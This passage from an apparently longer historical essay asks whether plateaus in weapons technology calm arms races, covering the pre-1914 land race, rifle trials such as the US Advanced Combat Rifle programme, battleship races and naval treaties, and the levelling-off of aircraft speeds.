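These programmes gave Germany a reason to act early. France had implemented its three-year law by calling up two new sets of conscripts in the autumn of 1913, so two-thirds of its serving soldiers were beginners. They would be trained by 1916, and Russia would have its railways and a larger army by 1917–18. Germany had paid for its 1913 law with a one-off wealth tax and would have struggled politically to finance another expansion. The younger Moltke told the chancellor in March 1914 that the army was in a relatively strong position. That July, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, risking a European war.

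| | 1866–70 | 1887–93 | 1910–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Prussia and its allies against France | Germany and Austria-Hungary against France and Russia | The same two blocs |
| State of the rifle | Needle gun against Chassepot | All the powers buying magazine rifles | Already replaced |
| Main competition | Weapons, men and railways | Men, with new rifles and forts | Men, mobilisation speed and railways |
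| Germany's military lead | Feared for, but intact | Feared for | Shrinking |
| Result | War | Stability with larger armies | War |

*The arms race* (2012), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of War*, describes the last race differently. It argues that comparisons of numbers overshadow technical change, which was just as important, and that the 25 years before 1914 saw more innovation than any earlier period. The two accounts can be reconciled because those 25 years include the last of the magazine rifles, the new field guns and much naval invention, while Stevenson's claim is about armies after 1910. The chapter also concludes that the race did not lead directly to war. Stevenson would call it a necessary condition for the war but far from a sufficient one, and the military advice of 1914 supports him at least on the timing.

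### Crossover points and crises

Stevenson finds only "mixed endorsement" in the three cases for Huntington's view that races in numbers are the more dangerous kind. The race of 1910–14, the least technological, ended in war, as Huntington would expect. But the race of 1866–70, the most technological, also ended in war, while the one in between ended peacefully.

Huntington's belief that an arms race is riskiest in its early phase fits these cases better. The two races that ended in war began suddenly, after Prussia's victory in 1866 and Russia's reorganisation in 1910, while the race of the late 1880s, which did not end in war, grew more gradually out of existing tensions.

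Stevenson puts more weight on crossover points. In 1870 and 1914 Germany went to war while it still had a military lead but believed it was about to lose it. Whether rifles were improving made no obvious difference to that belief. A rival could bring the crossover closer with more men, a longer term of service or a faster railway. But Germany's generals had the same fear in 1887, and Bismarck refused to act on it, so an approaching crossover does not make war inevitable. In the spring of 1914, German leaders were still considering more railways, more forts or a larger call-up as ways to keep their lead without fighting. All three cases concern Germany's lead over France, or over France and Russia, so they can't show how other states would behave.

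Diplomatic crises do more to explain why the 1880s ended differently. Conscription was unpopular everywhere, and governments could usually extend it only when voters saw a threat abroad. Before 1914 such threats came more and more often, with crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908–09, and the Balkan War of 1912–13. Each one led to more military preparation than the last. In late 1912 Russia added 350,000 men to its army by keeping its oldest conscripts in uniform instead of sending them home, and by early 1913 Europe had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than normal. After the Bulgarian crisis of 1887, by contrast, the Balkans had no major crisis for two decades.

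### What the plateau can explain

The rifle cannot explain why the arms race resumed, because it was on a plateau in both the quiet years before 1910 and the tense years after. Politics fits the timing much better. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1904–05 made Germany and Austria-Hungary unusually secure and weakened the case for larger armies. Good harvests after 1909 then calmed Russia and filled its treasury, and the crises gave every government a reason to arm.

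The plateau may have influenced what governments bought. A war minister in 1912 who wanted a stronger army could not ask for a rifle that would outclass the enemy's, as a French minister had in 1886, so he asked for more men and faster trains. Ministers had also asked for men and trains in the 1860s and 1880s, when much better rifles were available, so the plateau mostly removed rifles from their requests rather than creating new ones. It is hard to say how much money this freed, but equipment was a small enough share of army budgets that the saving on rifles could have paid for only part of the increase in manpower.

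The plateau also did not make the military balance easier to judge, which was one of its supposed benefits. By 1914 French and German infantry had broadly similar rifles, and each side could try to judge the other by counting soldiers. Yet each believed the other had the larger army. Even a correct count of men in uniform would have missed much of what worried the general staffs, such as the quality of reservists and how many days an army needed to reach the border.

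### Trying to double the soldier's chance of a hit

The assault rifle, a light automatic weapon that fires a smaller cartridge, later began a new period of improvement in infantry weapons. The United States adopted the M16 in the 1960s. By 1980 the assault rifle was maturing too, and an official study for Congress found that the M16A1 met the needs of the American forces. The study still recommended research into a much better successor. The Army then ran one of the most careful tests ever made of whether a rifle has reached a plateau.

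Shisler and Mango (1992), in *Advanced Combat Rifle (ACR) Program, Volume I, ACR Program Summary*, report that the program sought a weapon at least twice as likely as the M16A2, an improved M16, to hit a target at ordinary combat ranges. A more accurate barrel would not achieve that, because the M16A2 was already far more accurate than the person holding it. A mil, the unit used for such errors, is about one metre at a distance of a thousand metres. The M16A2's ammunition scattered by about 0.275 mils, or some 8 centimetres at 300 metres. The Army assumed that a soldier under stress would be off by about 3 mils at that distance, or 90 centimetres, and by 8 to 10 mils at close range.

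The designers therefore tried to compensate for bad aim. If one pull of the trigger sent out three projectiles in a controlled spread, the Army calculated, the chance that at least one would hit should roughly double. Four companies built rifles on this principle:

- AAI used flechettes, small steel darts, fired in bursts of three.
- Steyr also fired bursts of flechettes, from plastic cartridges.
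- Colt put two bullets into one cartridge.
- Heckler & Koch used cartridges without a metal case and fired its bursts at more than 2,000 rounds a minute, so that the bullets left before the recoil could spoil the soldier's aim.

In 1990 soldiers and airmen tested these rifles against the M16A2 on a specially built range at Fort Benning in Georgia. In the main trials, 36 men each fired every weapon. Targets appeared at 25 to 600 metres, some for only a second and a half and some moving at running speed. To put the men under stress, the testers made them exercise beforehand, simulated return fire and encouraged them to compete.

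None of the new rifles was more likely than the M16A2 to hit on the first trigger pull. The test found no statistically significant differences at short range. Between 75 and 300 metres, both flechette rifles were worse because their darts scattered more than twice as widely as bullets. Beyond 300 metres, the Heckler & Koch was also worse. Even telescopic sights brought no significant gain at the middle ranges.

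Shisler and Mango attribute the result mainly to the soldiers' aim, which was better than the Army had assumed. A burst wide enough to turn a very bad shot into a hit was too wide to help a moderately good one. The bursts also spread more widely than the Army had asked for, and Shisler and Mango doubted that anyone could make them tight enough to help.

This is good evidence that the chance of a hit with the first shot or burst had plateaued. But no peacetime test can reproduce the fear of being killed, and frightened soldiers may aim as badly as the Army first assumed. The rifle also still had room to improve in other ways. When fired automatically at short range, the two-bullet cartridges were more likely than the M16A2 to put an enemy out of action, partly because they hit more often with each pull of the trigger. The Heckler & Koch proved that cartridges without cases could work, which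 might have reduced the weight a soldier carried. Whether the rifle had plateaued therefore depended on whether an army cared most about accuracy, stopping power or weight.

The next American programmes pursued a different kind of improvement. In one of them, the Objective Individual Combat Weapon, a standard rifle was only the secondary part. *Acquisition of the Objective Individual Combat Weapon*, a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, describes the primary part as a launcher for rounds that burst in the air, so a soldier could hurt an enemy without hitting him directly. A separate airburst weapon, the XM25, reached Afghanistan in small numbers but, Breaking Defense reported, never came close to general issue.

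The Army also tried twice to buy a more conventional replacement for the M16 and its shorter version, the M4. It cancelled the first, the XM8, in 2005 after mishandling the competition, and then the second, the Individual Carbine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Army Requirement To Acquire Individual Carbine Not Justified* (2013) found that the Army had not shown that it needed a new carbine.

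The Army began replacing the M4 in its close-combat units in 2024. The new M7 rifle fires a more powerful 6.8-millimetre cartridge for use against enemies with or without body armour, and its sight measures the distance to the target with a laser and calculates where to aim. *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office, found that soldiers could hit targets at longer distances and that the ammunition was generally more lethal than the older round against the targets tested. But soldiers complained of noxious gas from the weapons, very hot suppressors and an awkward sight.

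Much of the gain therefore came from the cartridge and the electronics, and the extra power had drawbacks. The M7 comes with 20-round magazines, while the M16A2 used 30-round ones. Less than three years after the first units received the M7, the Army was preparing to replace it with the M8, a shorter and lighter rifle from the same manufacturer. Seck (2026) reported in *It's official* that the first M8s would go to units at Fort Bragg in December 2026.

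## Did the battleship races end because battleships stopped improving?

No battleship race between the 1840s and the Second World War ended because battleships had stopped improving. Britain and France gave up racing in the 1860s while ship design was changing radically, and the Anglo-German race slackened in 1912 while ships were still growing fast. Battleship design settled down for a while in the 1890s, but Britain, France and Russia then raced to build more of the same ships. A treaty brought about the only real halt, in 1922.

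### Steam and iron, 1841–66

For nearly a century before 1841, the French navy had about two-thirds as many seamen as the British. That year, after a quarrel over Syria, France raised the number almost to the British level, and later planned large extensions to its dockyards. Huntington dates the race from 1841 and describes it as at first a race in numbers. It died down when King Louis Philippe fell in 1848, then revived under Napoleon III, who wanted steam warships.

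The *Napoléon*, which France launched in 1850, carried 92 guns and could steam at 13 knots. The Royal Navy had nothing as good for two years. Steam alarmed the British because an invading fleet would no longer depend on the wind. The Duke of Wellington had warned in 1847 that France could now send an army across the Channel whenever it chose.

The next race was over ironclads, warships with iron armour. Breemer's *The Great Race* describes an Admiralty review of 1858 that identified two French threats, a familiar one that was already outdated and the new ironclad, which seemed likely to change the nature of sea power. France laid down four ironclads that year and launched the first, the *Gloire*, in November 1859. Britain launched the *Warrior* a year later. It was faster than the *Gloire*, with heavier armour and more powerful guns, but France was building more ships. In the autumn of 1860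 the French started building ten more ironclads. The British found out only the following February, and responded with a programme of nine. In February 1863 each navy had four ironclads ready for action, and the French ones carried 146 guns to the British 116.

France was an unlikely pioneer of iron ships. Its dockyards usually held twice as much timber as Britain's, and it had less coal and iron. It innovated because it was losing the existing race, but in the long run iron suited Britain better. By 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen, and its guns were heavier.

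Stevenson, who edited *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016) with Mahnken and Maiolo, plays down the danger to Britain, which had more warships than France throughout. France could still have led in ironclads, because many of Britain's ships were wooden and could not stand up to an ironclad.

The race was already slowing when Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and forced Napoleon III to concentrate on his army. Warship design was still changing rapidly, so a plateau cannot explain why the French gave up. Britain's larger iron industry and greater wealth can explain it, and the threat from the Prussian army gave France a reason not to try again soon.

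### A settled design, and more of it

Blanken and Lepore cite the political scientist Richard Stoll's view that naval technology was relatively stable between 1880 and 1906. That description fits the second half of the period much better than the first. The chaotic advance that Moran described lasted until the mid-1880s, and navies then added quick-firing guns and destroyers to fend off torpedo boats. Matthew Seligmann, who wrote on the Anglo-German race for the same volume as Stevenson, thinks battleship design settled in 1894, when Britain launched the *Majestic* class. After that, battleships improved only in small steps for about twelve years.

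Those years were part of Britain's naval race against France and Russia, which lasted from 1884 to about 1904. Under its "two-power standard", Britain aimed to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined. It feared that France and Russia would join forces to cut its route through the Mediterranean, and it had disputes with them from North Africa to East Asia. A settled ship design did not resolve these disputes, but it made the standard easier to apply, since the number of battleships is a better measure of a navy's strength when the ships are alike. Huntington considered this race mainly quantitative and found that the two sides' budgets and fleets rose and fell together.

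Britain counted its rivals' ships even when designs were changing. Stoll (1992), in *Steaming in the Dark?*, modeled the size of the British navy from 1860 to 1913 very accurately by assuming that decision makers followed simple rules and looked mainly at their rivals' stock of weapons. That period includes the ironclad and the dreadnought as well as the quiet years between them. The plateau therefore probably made counting more reliable but was not the reason Britain did it.

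The race ended for reasons largely unrelated to ship design. The French navy declined under a new minister, Camille Pelletan, in 1902–03, and Japan destroyed nearly all of Russia's Pacific and Baltic fleets in 1904–05. The colonial agreements that Moran emphasised then removed much of the reason for racing. Britain had kept its lead for twenty years, but it had to reduce its presence in American and East Asian waters to do so.

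### A challenger who counted on a plateau

The settled design also encouraged Germany to start its own race. In June 1897 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, the incoming head of Germany's Imperial Navy Office, proposed a fleet directed against Britain, and Germany began building it under the Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900. He wanted it mainly for political leverage in peacetime. Under his "risk theory", the fleet could be weaker than the Royal Navy as long as Britain, even if it won, would lose too many ships to face France and Russia afterwards.

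According to Seligmann, Tirpitz thought Germany could afford this because the two countries would compete only in the number of battleships. Many British battleships were far away guarding the empire. German ships had to fight only in the North Sea, so they could do without long range and comfortable quarters, and conscripts could man them cheaply. Tirpitz also expected the cost of a battleship to stay fairly steady, because the design had hardly changed since 1894. His programme would take at least two decades.

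The argument that plateaus calm arms races omits the danger that a stable design helps a country that is far behind plan to catch up. Such planning is difficult when ships go out of date every few years. Once the design settles, the country can work out how many ships it needs, spread the cost over twenty budgets and start building.

### What the *Dreadnought* did to Britain's lead

Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, in 1904, changed battleship design. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, had a main battery of heavy guns all of one calibre, and steam turbines instead of older engines. It was bigger, faster and more heavily armed than any earlier battleship. People soon called later battleships dreadnoughts and earlier ones pre-dreadnoughts.

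The new ship devalued Britain's lead because that lead consisted of pre-dreadnoughts. Britain had 63 of them to Germany's 26, a ratio of well over two to one. By 1908 it had authorised twelve dreadnoughts to Germany's nine, a ratio of only four to three. One British expert later calculated that Britain had in effect written off 75 warships and Germany 28. Many Germans welcomed the change, and parity with Britain began to seem possible.

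Fisher went ahead for two reasons. One was that somebody else would have built such a ship anyway. Several navies had been considering one since 1903, and the United States authorised two comparable ships in March 1905. The other was that Britain could build warships faster, and in greater numbers, than any other country, so it could replace obsolete ships sooner than its rivals. In a method he called "plunging", Fisher would wait until a rival had committed itself to a design and then answer with one that was "50 per cent better". This reversed the navy's old policy of not making its own ships obsolete, which Nathaniel Barnaby, an earlier director of naval construction, had favoured.

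Events mostly proved Fisher right. Huntington calculates that German strength in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster, less armoured ships with guns as big as a battleship's) peaked at 64 per cent of British strength in 1911. Britain lost part of its lead but, unlike with ironclads, never came close to losing all of it.

The *Dreadnought* also gave smaller navies a new start. Brazil ordered three new battleships in 1906, and Argentina and Chile each ordered two. Brazil then ran short of money, its sailors mutinied over their conditions, and in 1912 it cancelled its third ship, which went to Turkey. Argentina slowed down once Brazil did, so this race also slowed while battleships were still improving.

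### Bigger ships and a slackening race

The displacement, or weight, of British battleships rose by almost 80 per cent in the eight years between the *Dreadnought* and the *Queen Elizabeth*. Armour, guns and engines were only part of the extra cost. A shell for a 13.5-inch gun cost £105, twice as much as one for a 12-inch gun. Ships also needed radio, mechanical computers for aiming and, increasingly, oil fuel. The Royal Navy's spending on oil rose from £3,614 in 1902–03 to £770,000 in 1913.

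| | Before the *Dreadnought* | On the eve of war |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest guns on new British battleships | 12-inch | 15-inch |
| Cost of a British battleship | £1.54 million (*Lord Nelson*) | £3.01 million (*Queen Elizabeth*) |
| Cost of a German battleship | 24 million marks (*Braunschweig* class) | 50 million marks (*Bayern* class, projected) |
| British naval budget | £36.8 million (1904–05) | £48.7 million (1913–14) |
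| German naval budget | 233 million marks (1905) | 479 million marks (1914) |

The race nevertheless slowed from 1912. Germany cut the number of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) it began each year from four to two, and even Tirpitz came to accept a British lead of sixteen to ten. A plateau does not explain the slowdown, because ships were growing faster than ever when it began.

One explanation for the end of the race, which German officials gave themselves, is that Britain could build more ships. Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the German chancellor, wrote in 1914 that Britain would always be able to "build twice what we can". Another is that Britain could better afford the race. The German naval budget more than doubled in nine years while the British one rose by about a third, but at roughly 20 marks to the pound, Germany was still spending only about half as much as Britain.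 Britain could also raise more money because the "People's Budget" of 1909 had broadened its taxes. The German government lacked a comparable tax base and had to pay for a wider Kiel Canal and deeper harbours as well as ships.

The immediate cause was Germany's decision, in the winter of 1911–12, to put its army first. A crisis with France over Morocco in 1911 had left German leaders disappointed in the fleet as a means of political pressure and worried about their strength on land. When Tirpitz tried in 1913 to speed up the building of capital ships again, the chancellor and the treasury stopped him. Germany could not pay for two races at once, and it was losing the naval one. The money went into the land race of 1910–14, so the arms competition shifted to land rather than easing overall.

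These figures are also evidence against part of Huntington's theory. He thought that rapid innovation keeps rivals close to equality, and wrote that Britain could never have established its clear lead in dreadnoughts if Germany had introduced a "super-Dreadnought" in 1909. In fact Britain introduced the super-dreadnought, with the 13.5-inch guns of the *Orion* class, and kept its lead. A single new type of ship helped the weaker side by making existing ships obsolete, but a steady stream of new types helped the richer side, which could afford each one and usually had it first. Seligmann thinks Britain would probably have won a race purely in numbers as well, since it had just won one against France and Russia. Germany probably lost because it had fewer resources, though the pace of innovation may have affected how quickly it lost.

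Even the Royal Navy, which was winning, found the balance hard to judge. In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of it, compared recent building programmes and found that the new British ships could fire 215,000 pounds of shell in one broadside, against 55,120 for the German ones. Sir John Jellicoe, the Second Sea Lord, compared the ships' displacement instead and concluded that it was "highly dangerous" to assume the British ones were even equal, but he did not persuade Churchill.

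### Ready ships and unwelcome offers

Fisher had also made the Royal Navy compete in readiness for war. German crews consisted largely of conscripts who served for three years, and each October raw recruits replaced the most experienced men. A British naval attaché reported that many German officers did not consider their ships fit to fight between October and February. The German fleet's leaders complained that it was ready for only four months of the year. Germans were frightened when a British minister boasted that his navy would strike before the other side had read about the war in the newspapers.

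Germany tried to close this gap in 1912. Its new naval law added only a few battleships but 15,000 officers and men, and Churchill calculated that it would put about four-fifths of the German navy permanently on a war footing. He gave up his plan to trim the British budget. But the German navy could not find enough engineers and petty officers, and by 1914 it had three fewer ships in full commission than Churchill had expected.

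Britain and Germany both offered to limit the race, but each wanted to stop the part it found inconvenient. Churchill proposed a naval "holiday", a year in which neither country would start new capital ships. This would have preserved Britain's lead in numbers, and Germany saw no advantage in it. Germany preferred limits on the size of ships and guns, which would have restored the stable costs Tirpitz had based his plan on. When Tirpitz sounded out the British about this in 1908, Fisher replied, "Tell him I'll see him d—d first." Such limits would have been close to an agreed plateau, and Britain refused them because continued improvement hurt Germany more.

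### What losing did to Tirpitz

A slowing race did not make the loser more peaceful. While Tirpitz believed in his plan, he argued for restraint, because he needed about twenty years of peace to finish the fleet. Seligmann finds that this restraint disappeared once the race was clearly lost. Tirpitz could admit that his life's work had failed, or he could support a war while the navy might still play some part in it. In October 1913 he said that a great nation should fight "for the highest goal", even if it lost, rather than give up its future without honour.

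The new attitude was tied to particular dates. German dreadnoughts could not pass easily between the Baltic and the North Sea until Germany finished widening the Kiel Canal in the summer of 1914. Soon after that, new ships would increase Britain's lead. Jellicoe had independently worked out that Britain would be weakest relative to Germany at the end of 1914 and the beginning of 1915.

This is the logic of preventive war, even though Germany, as the weaker naval power, had no lead to lose. It shows that a state that gives up a race may still be dangerous if it expects its position to get worse. But Tirpitz did not make the decision to go to war in 1914, and Stevenson considers the land race a more direct cause of the war's outbreak and timing. Losing the naval race removed one voice for restraint from a government that had other reasons to fight.

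### A ceiling by agreement

The next battleship race began before the war had ended. In 1916 the United States started a programme meant to give it a navy "second to none", which by 1917 included ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan, which aimed at 70 per cent of American strength, expanded its plans to keep up, and Britain responded in 1920 with designs better than either country's. By November 1921 the United States had laid down fifteen capital ships, Japan had begun or ordered fourteen and Britain eight. These ships would displace 40,000 to 50,000 tons each and carry 16- or 18-inch guns, so the technology was still far from a plateau.

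The money was running out, however. Japan spent 31.6 per cent of its national budget on its navy in 1921. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought a race with the Americans would end in "bankruptcy or war". The United States could afford to win, but President Warren Harding wanted lower taxes. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington. On the opening day he surprised them by proposing to halt all work on new capital ships and scrap many existing ones.

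The Washington treaty of February 1922 set both quantitative and qualitative limits:

- Total tonnage in capital ships was to follow a ratio of 5 for Britain, 5 for the United States, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Separate limits on aircraft carriers followed a similar pattern but gave France and Italy a slightly larger share.
- No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.
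- With a few exceptions, nobody would start a new capital ship for ten years.

A timetable for scrapping and replacing ships ran to 1945, by which time Britain and the United States would each have fifteen capital ships and Japan nine. Each government could therefore see many years in advance what its rivals would have.

All three leading powers had something to gain from the treaty. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that it would cap Japan's fleet at the largest size Japan could afford and the American fleet far below the size the United States could build. Britain conceded equality to the Americans, but it mostly gave up old ships while they gave up new ones. Domestic support for the race was weak in all the main countries, so it would probably have slowed even without a treaty, but the treaty made the slowdown mutual and set a date for it.

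### Where the competition went

After the treaty restricted battleship building, navies built up their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Some of this was rivalry shifting from battleships, but Maiolo's chapter on the interwar navies attributes most of it to the need to replace outdated vessels and keep shipyards in work. The rivalry was clearest in heavy cruisers. The treaty had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but had not limited their number, and the maximum size soon became standard.

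By the spring of 1926 Britain had built or was building nine of these cruisers and Japan eight, while the United States had not laid down any. Many American officers felt that Britain had cheated them of the equality it had promised. Negotiators at Geneva in 1927 agreed on destroyers and submarines, but the conference broke up over cruisers. Britain wanted many light ones to protect its trade, and the Americans wanted larger ones with the range to cross the Pacific. The United States then authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers over three years, and some journalists and naval planners began to write about a coming Anglo-American war.

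No such war was likely, because both countries were satisfied with the world as it was. In 1929 a new president, Herbert Hoover, and a new prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, overruled their admirals. The London treaty of 1930 extended the ratios to cruisers and destroyers, at 5:5:3.5 for the United States, Britain and Japan, and prolonged the pause in battleship building until 1936. Governments were able to extend the limits to cruisers after competition moved there, but this took eight years and a change of leaders in both countries.

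The treaty limited carrier tonnage but also gave navies a reason to build carriers. It allowed the United States and Japan to convert some unfinished capital ships that they would otherwise have had to scrap. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began this way. The limits on battleships therefore helped produce early examples of the carriers that would replace them.

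Limits also encouraged unusual designs. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to small warships, so in the late 1920s German designers put 11-inch guns on a ship of about 10,000 tons. Few ships were both faster and more heavily armed than this "pocket battleship". It was well suited to raiding merchant shipping, and other navies designed new battlecruisers to hunt it.

Britain did not want this sort of innovation to spread. Before 1914 some of its admirals had worried less about German battleships than about a German campaign against the merchant ships that brought Britain its food. In 1935 Britain agreed to let Hitler build a navy 35 per cent as large as its own. The Admiralty cared more about Germany's promise to respect the limits on each type of ship, which would commit Germany to an ordinary battle fleet. Britain also ran a deception campaign to convince other navies that sonar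 had solved the problem of submarines. Displacement can be more dangerous to the leading power than the original race, so Britain tried to keep its rivals competing in battleships, which it knew how to beat.

### The collapse of the ceiling

The treaties depended on governments that accepted the existing order. Japan began conquering Manchuria in 1931, Hitler took power in 1933 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935. One faction in the Japanese navy had valued the ratio because it restrained a much richer rival. Another, which saw it as a humiliation and a way to stop Japan's expansion in China, gained control in 1933–35, amid economic crisis and political murders. At a second London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan demanded the same total tonnage as Britain and the United States and walked out when they refused.

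Britain, the United States and France agreed on a weaker treaty in March 1936. Italy promised to comply but would not sign while it was under League of Nations sanctions over Ethiopia. The treaty dropped the ratios but kept limits on the size and guns of each type of ship, and it required governments to tell one another their building plans. The British hoped that openness would reduce mistrust, but they also badly needed their rivals to build slowly. The long pause in orders under the earlier treaties, together with the Depression, had halved British capacity to build warships between 1929 and 1935, eroding the industrial advantage that had let Britain outbuild Tirpitz's fleet before the First World War. As a result, Britain could replace old ships but not enlarge its fleet until about 1941.

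Cheating was easy because a battleship's weight, unlike the number of battleships in a fleet, is hard to judge from the outside. When the Admiralty discovered in 1936–37 that Italian and German ships exceeded the limits, it decided that keeping the treaty mattered more than protesting. Japan, no longer bound by any limit, went much further. In November 1937 it began building the first of its *Yamato*-class battleships, which weighed 70,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. British and American intelligence had expected ships of 45,000 tons.

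In March 1938 Britain, the United States and France raised their own limit on battleship size to 45,000 tons. In January 1939 Hitler gave priority to a plan that included six battleships of 60,000 tons, and in April he denounced the naval agreement with Britain. The United States ended the contest in July 1940 by authorising a 70 per cent increase in the total tonnage of its fighting ships, which nobody else could match. Japan had doubled the size of the battleship within two years of walking out of the naval talks, so the 35,000-ton limit had held back a technology that still had room to grow.

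### What the ceiling achieved

For about fourteen years the treaty ceiling nearly stopped the building of capital ships. It saved all five countries money, ended a race that had already begun, and helped Britain remain the equal of a country that could have outbuilt it. Sceptics such as Gray argue that arms control works only when relations are good enough to make it unnecessary. Maiolo answers that it can prolong a leading power's advantage, and the British case supports him for the 1920s. The evidence from the 1930s fits the sceptics' view better, since the treaties failed as soon as a major power wanted to change the balance.

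The ceiling contributed little, if anything, to the war that followed. Large warships took so long to build that the naval plans of the late 1930s extended to the mid-1940s and beyond, and most admirals wanted several more years of peace. Huntington thought Japan's attack in 1941 was partly preventive, but Maiolo gives much more weight to the country's shrinking access to industrial resources. That problem would have been just as urgent if neither side had begun building another battleship.

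## Where did air competition go when aircraft stopped getting faster?

Military aircraft have stopped getting faster twice. The top speed of propeller fighters levelled off at around 450 miles an hour during the Second World War, before jet engines made higher speeds possible. The top speed of jet fighters levelled off in the 1960s at 2 to 2.5 times the speed of sound, and the newest ones are no faster. Air forces kept competing on missiles, radar, agility, stealth and range, and more recently on uncrewed aircraft. Much of this competition began before speed levelled off, and the anti-aircraft missile helped cause the second plateau.

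### The race of the 1930s

Governments tried to limit air forces as they had limited battleships, but they never agreed on a cap. In March 1933, at the Geneva disarmament conference, Britain proposed to abolish bombing and cap every air force, with 500 aircraft for itself and 25 for Portugal. The historian Richard Overy, writing in the same volume as Stevenson, attributes the failure to Britain's wish to keep bombers for policing its empire. Other delegations would not accept an exception for the British Empire. Hitler's government then argued that Germany had no choice but to rearm in the air, and it began doing so seriously in 1934. Within about five years, air forces grew from a few hundred front-line aircraft to thousands.

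Aircraft were also changing quickly. The typical warplane of the 1920s was a wood-and-fabric biplane, with one wing above the other. By the late 1930s the best were all-metal monoplanes, with a single wing. Loftin's history of aircraft design, *Quest for Performance* (1985), puts the top speed of the fastest types in service at about 125 miles an hour in 1920 and nearly 450 during the Second World War. A new model often took less than two years to design and test, so an air force that bought heavily in one year could have an obsolete fleet soon afterwards.

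Mussolini wanted a large air force for show, and by 1940 Italy had too many biplanes and light bombers. Half of France's aircraft were still biplanes in 1938. Germany first built mostly trainers, which made up 6,228 of the 10,675 aircraft it produced between 1933 and April 1937. It waited for better designs before building combat aircraft in bulk.

Overy found few real secret weapons in this race, although politicians and airmen suspected them. Firms traded aircraft and engines across borders, some bombers were adapted from airliners, and all the major powers worked on radar. This supports Huntington's view that rivals tend to make the same advances at about the same time.

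### The knock-out blow

The British politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Many people in Britain expected a "knock-out blow", an air attack heavy enough to defeat the country almost at once. *World police for world peace* (2009) describes two common responses. Some wanted an air force equal to any within striking distance of Britain. The left, where many also believed in the knock-out blow, preferred disarmament.

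Poor intelligence made the fear worse. In 1935 Malcolm Christie, a former British air attaché in Berlin, sent London reports that treated German trainers and transports as fighters and bombers. British estimates were close to the truth by the late 1930s, but American ones were not:

| American estimate | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| German front-line aircraft, 1939 | At least 14,500 | 3,609 |
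| German yearly output, estimated in 1939 | 17,500, rising to 25,000 | 10,247 in 1940 |
| German yearly output, estimated in January 1941 | 48,000 | 11,776 |

Analysts had assumed, among other things, that a German factory produced as much as an American one with the same floor space. Overy thinks such estimates help explain why President Franklin Roosevelt set an initial target of 50,000 aircraft. Evan Mawdsley, who wrote on armies for the same volume, says the Soviet Union was outproducing Germany before the war. It made 4,400 military aircraft in 1937 and at least twice as many in 1939.

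Bombers could do much less than people feared. *The Next War in the Air*, a history of the British fear of bombing, calls the knock-out blow "a myth with consequences". The Royal Air Force (RAF), which believed in bombing more firmly than almost any other air force, entered the war without an effective bombsight or electronic navigation aids. The belligerents also agreed at first not to bomb cities. Germany's heavy bombing of Britain in 1940–41 killed many people but did not force a surrender.

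Historians disagree about how serious those consequences were. Some argue that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 because he expected Germany to bomb London if there was a war. Overy replies that Britain and France were prepared to fight if Germany invaded unilaterally, and that the air threat played little part in the 1939 crisis over Poland. Britain and Germany each hoped in vain that its bombers would deter the other from war.

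Fear of bombers led Britain, from 1936, to give priority to a defence system that linked radar, fast monoplane fighters and anti-aircraft guns. The system withstood the German air force in 1940. Competition was therefore already moving from bombers to defences against them long before aircraft reached any limit on speed.

### Why the propeller ran out of speed

An aircraft's top speed rises roughly with the cube root of the ratio of its engine power to its drag area, a measure of how much air resistance it meets. The SPAD XIII, one of the best fighters of 1918, had 200 horsepower and a drag area of 8.33 square feet. The American P-51 of the Second World War had 1,490 horsepower and 3.8 square feet. Its ratio of power to drag area was about sixteen times as high, which implies a top speed only about 2.5 times as high. To double the speed again, designers would have needed eight times as much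 power for the same drag area.

They also ran into the speed of sound, or Mach 1. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so it can reach Mach 1 while the aircraft is still well below it. Shock waves then form, which increase drag and may reduce lift. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Mach 1*, the test pilot Ralph Virden lost control of a P-38 fighter in a dive at only Mach 0.675 in November 1941.

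Propellers reach this limit first because their blades spin as well as move forward. Suppose an aircraft flies at 437 miles an hour, the P-51's top speed, and its blade tips rotate at 570. The tips then move through the air at the square root of 437² + 570², or about 718 miles an hour, which is faster than the speed of sound at 25,000 feet, about 690. More engine power is then of limited help, because the propeller turns it into thrust less efficiently. Aviation Week reports that a Spitfire fighter reached Mach 0.92 and lost its propeller in British dive trials that began in 1943.

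Loftin concludes that propeller aircraft with piston engines had reached a plateau by 1945, "with little expectation of major improvement". The speed records are good evidence for this. A German aircraft reached 469 miles an hour in 1938, and the propeller record 31 years later was only 483.

The jet engine needs no propeller, and by September 1946 a British jet had reached 616 miles an hour. Swept-back wings delayed the worst effects of shock waves. In the early 1950s, better aerodynamics and afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, roughly doubled the top speed of fighters in service.

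The propeller plateau is weak evidence about whether plateaus calm arms races, because it arrived in the middle of a world war, when engineers were already developing jets. Not everyone in charge understood the new technology. At a test of an early jet, Ernst Udet, who ran the German air force's technical department, supposedly asked how it flew without a motor.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s, while jets were still getting rapidly faster, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. At an air display near Moscow in July 1955, Soviet organisers reportedly flew the same few Bison jet bombers past foreign observers more than once to make them look more numerous. American intelligence later forecast that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

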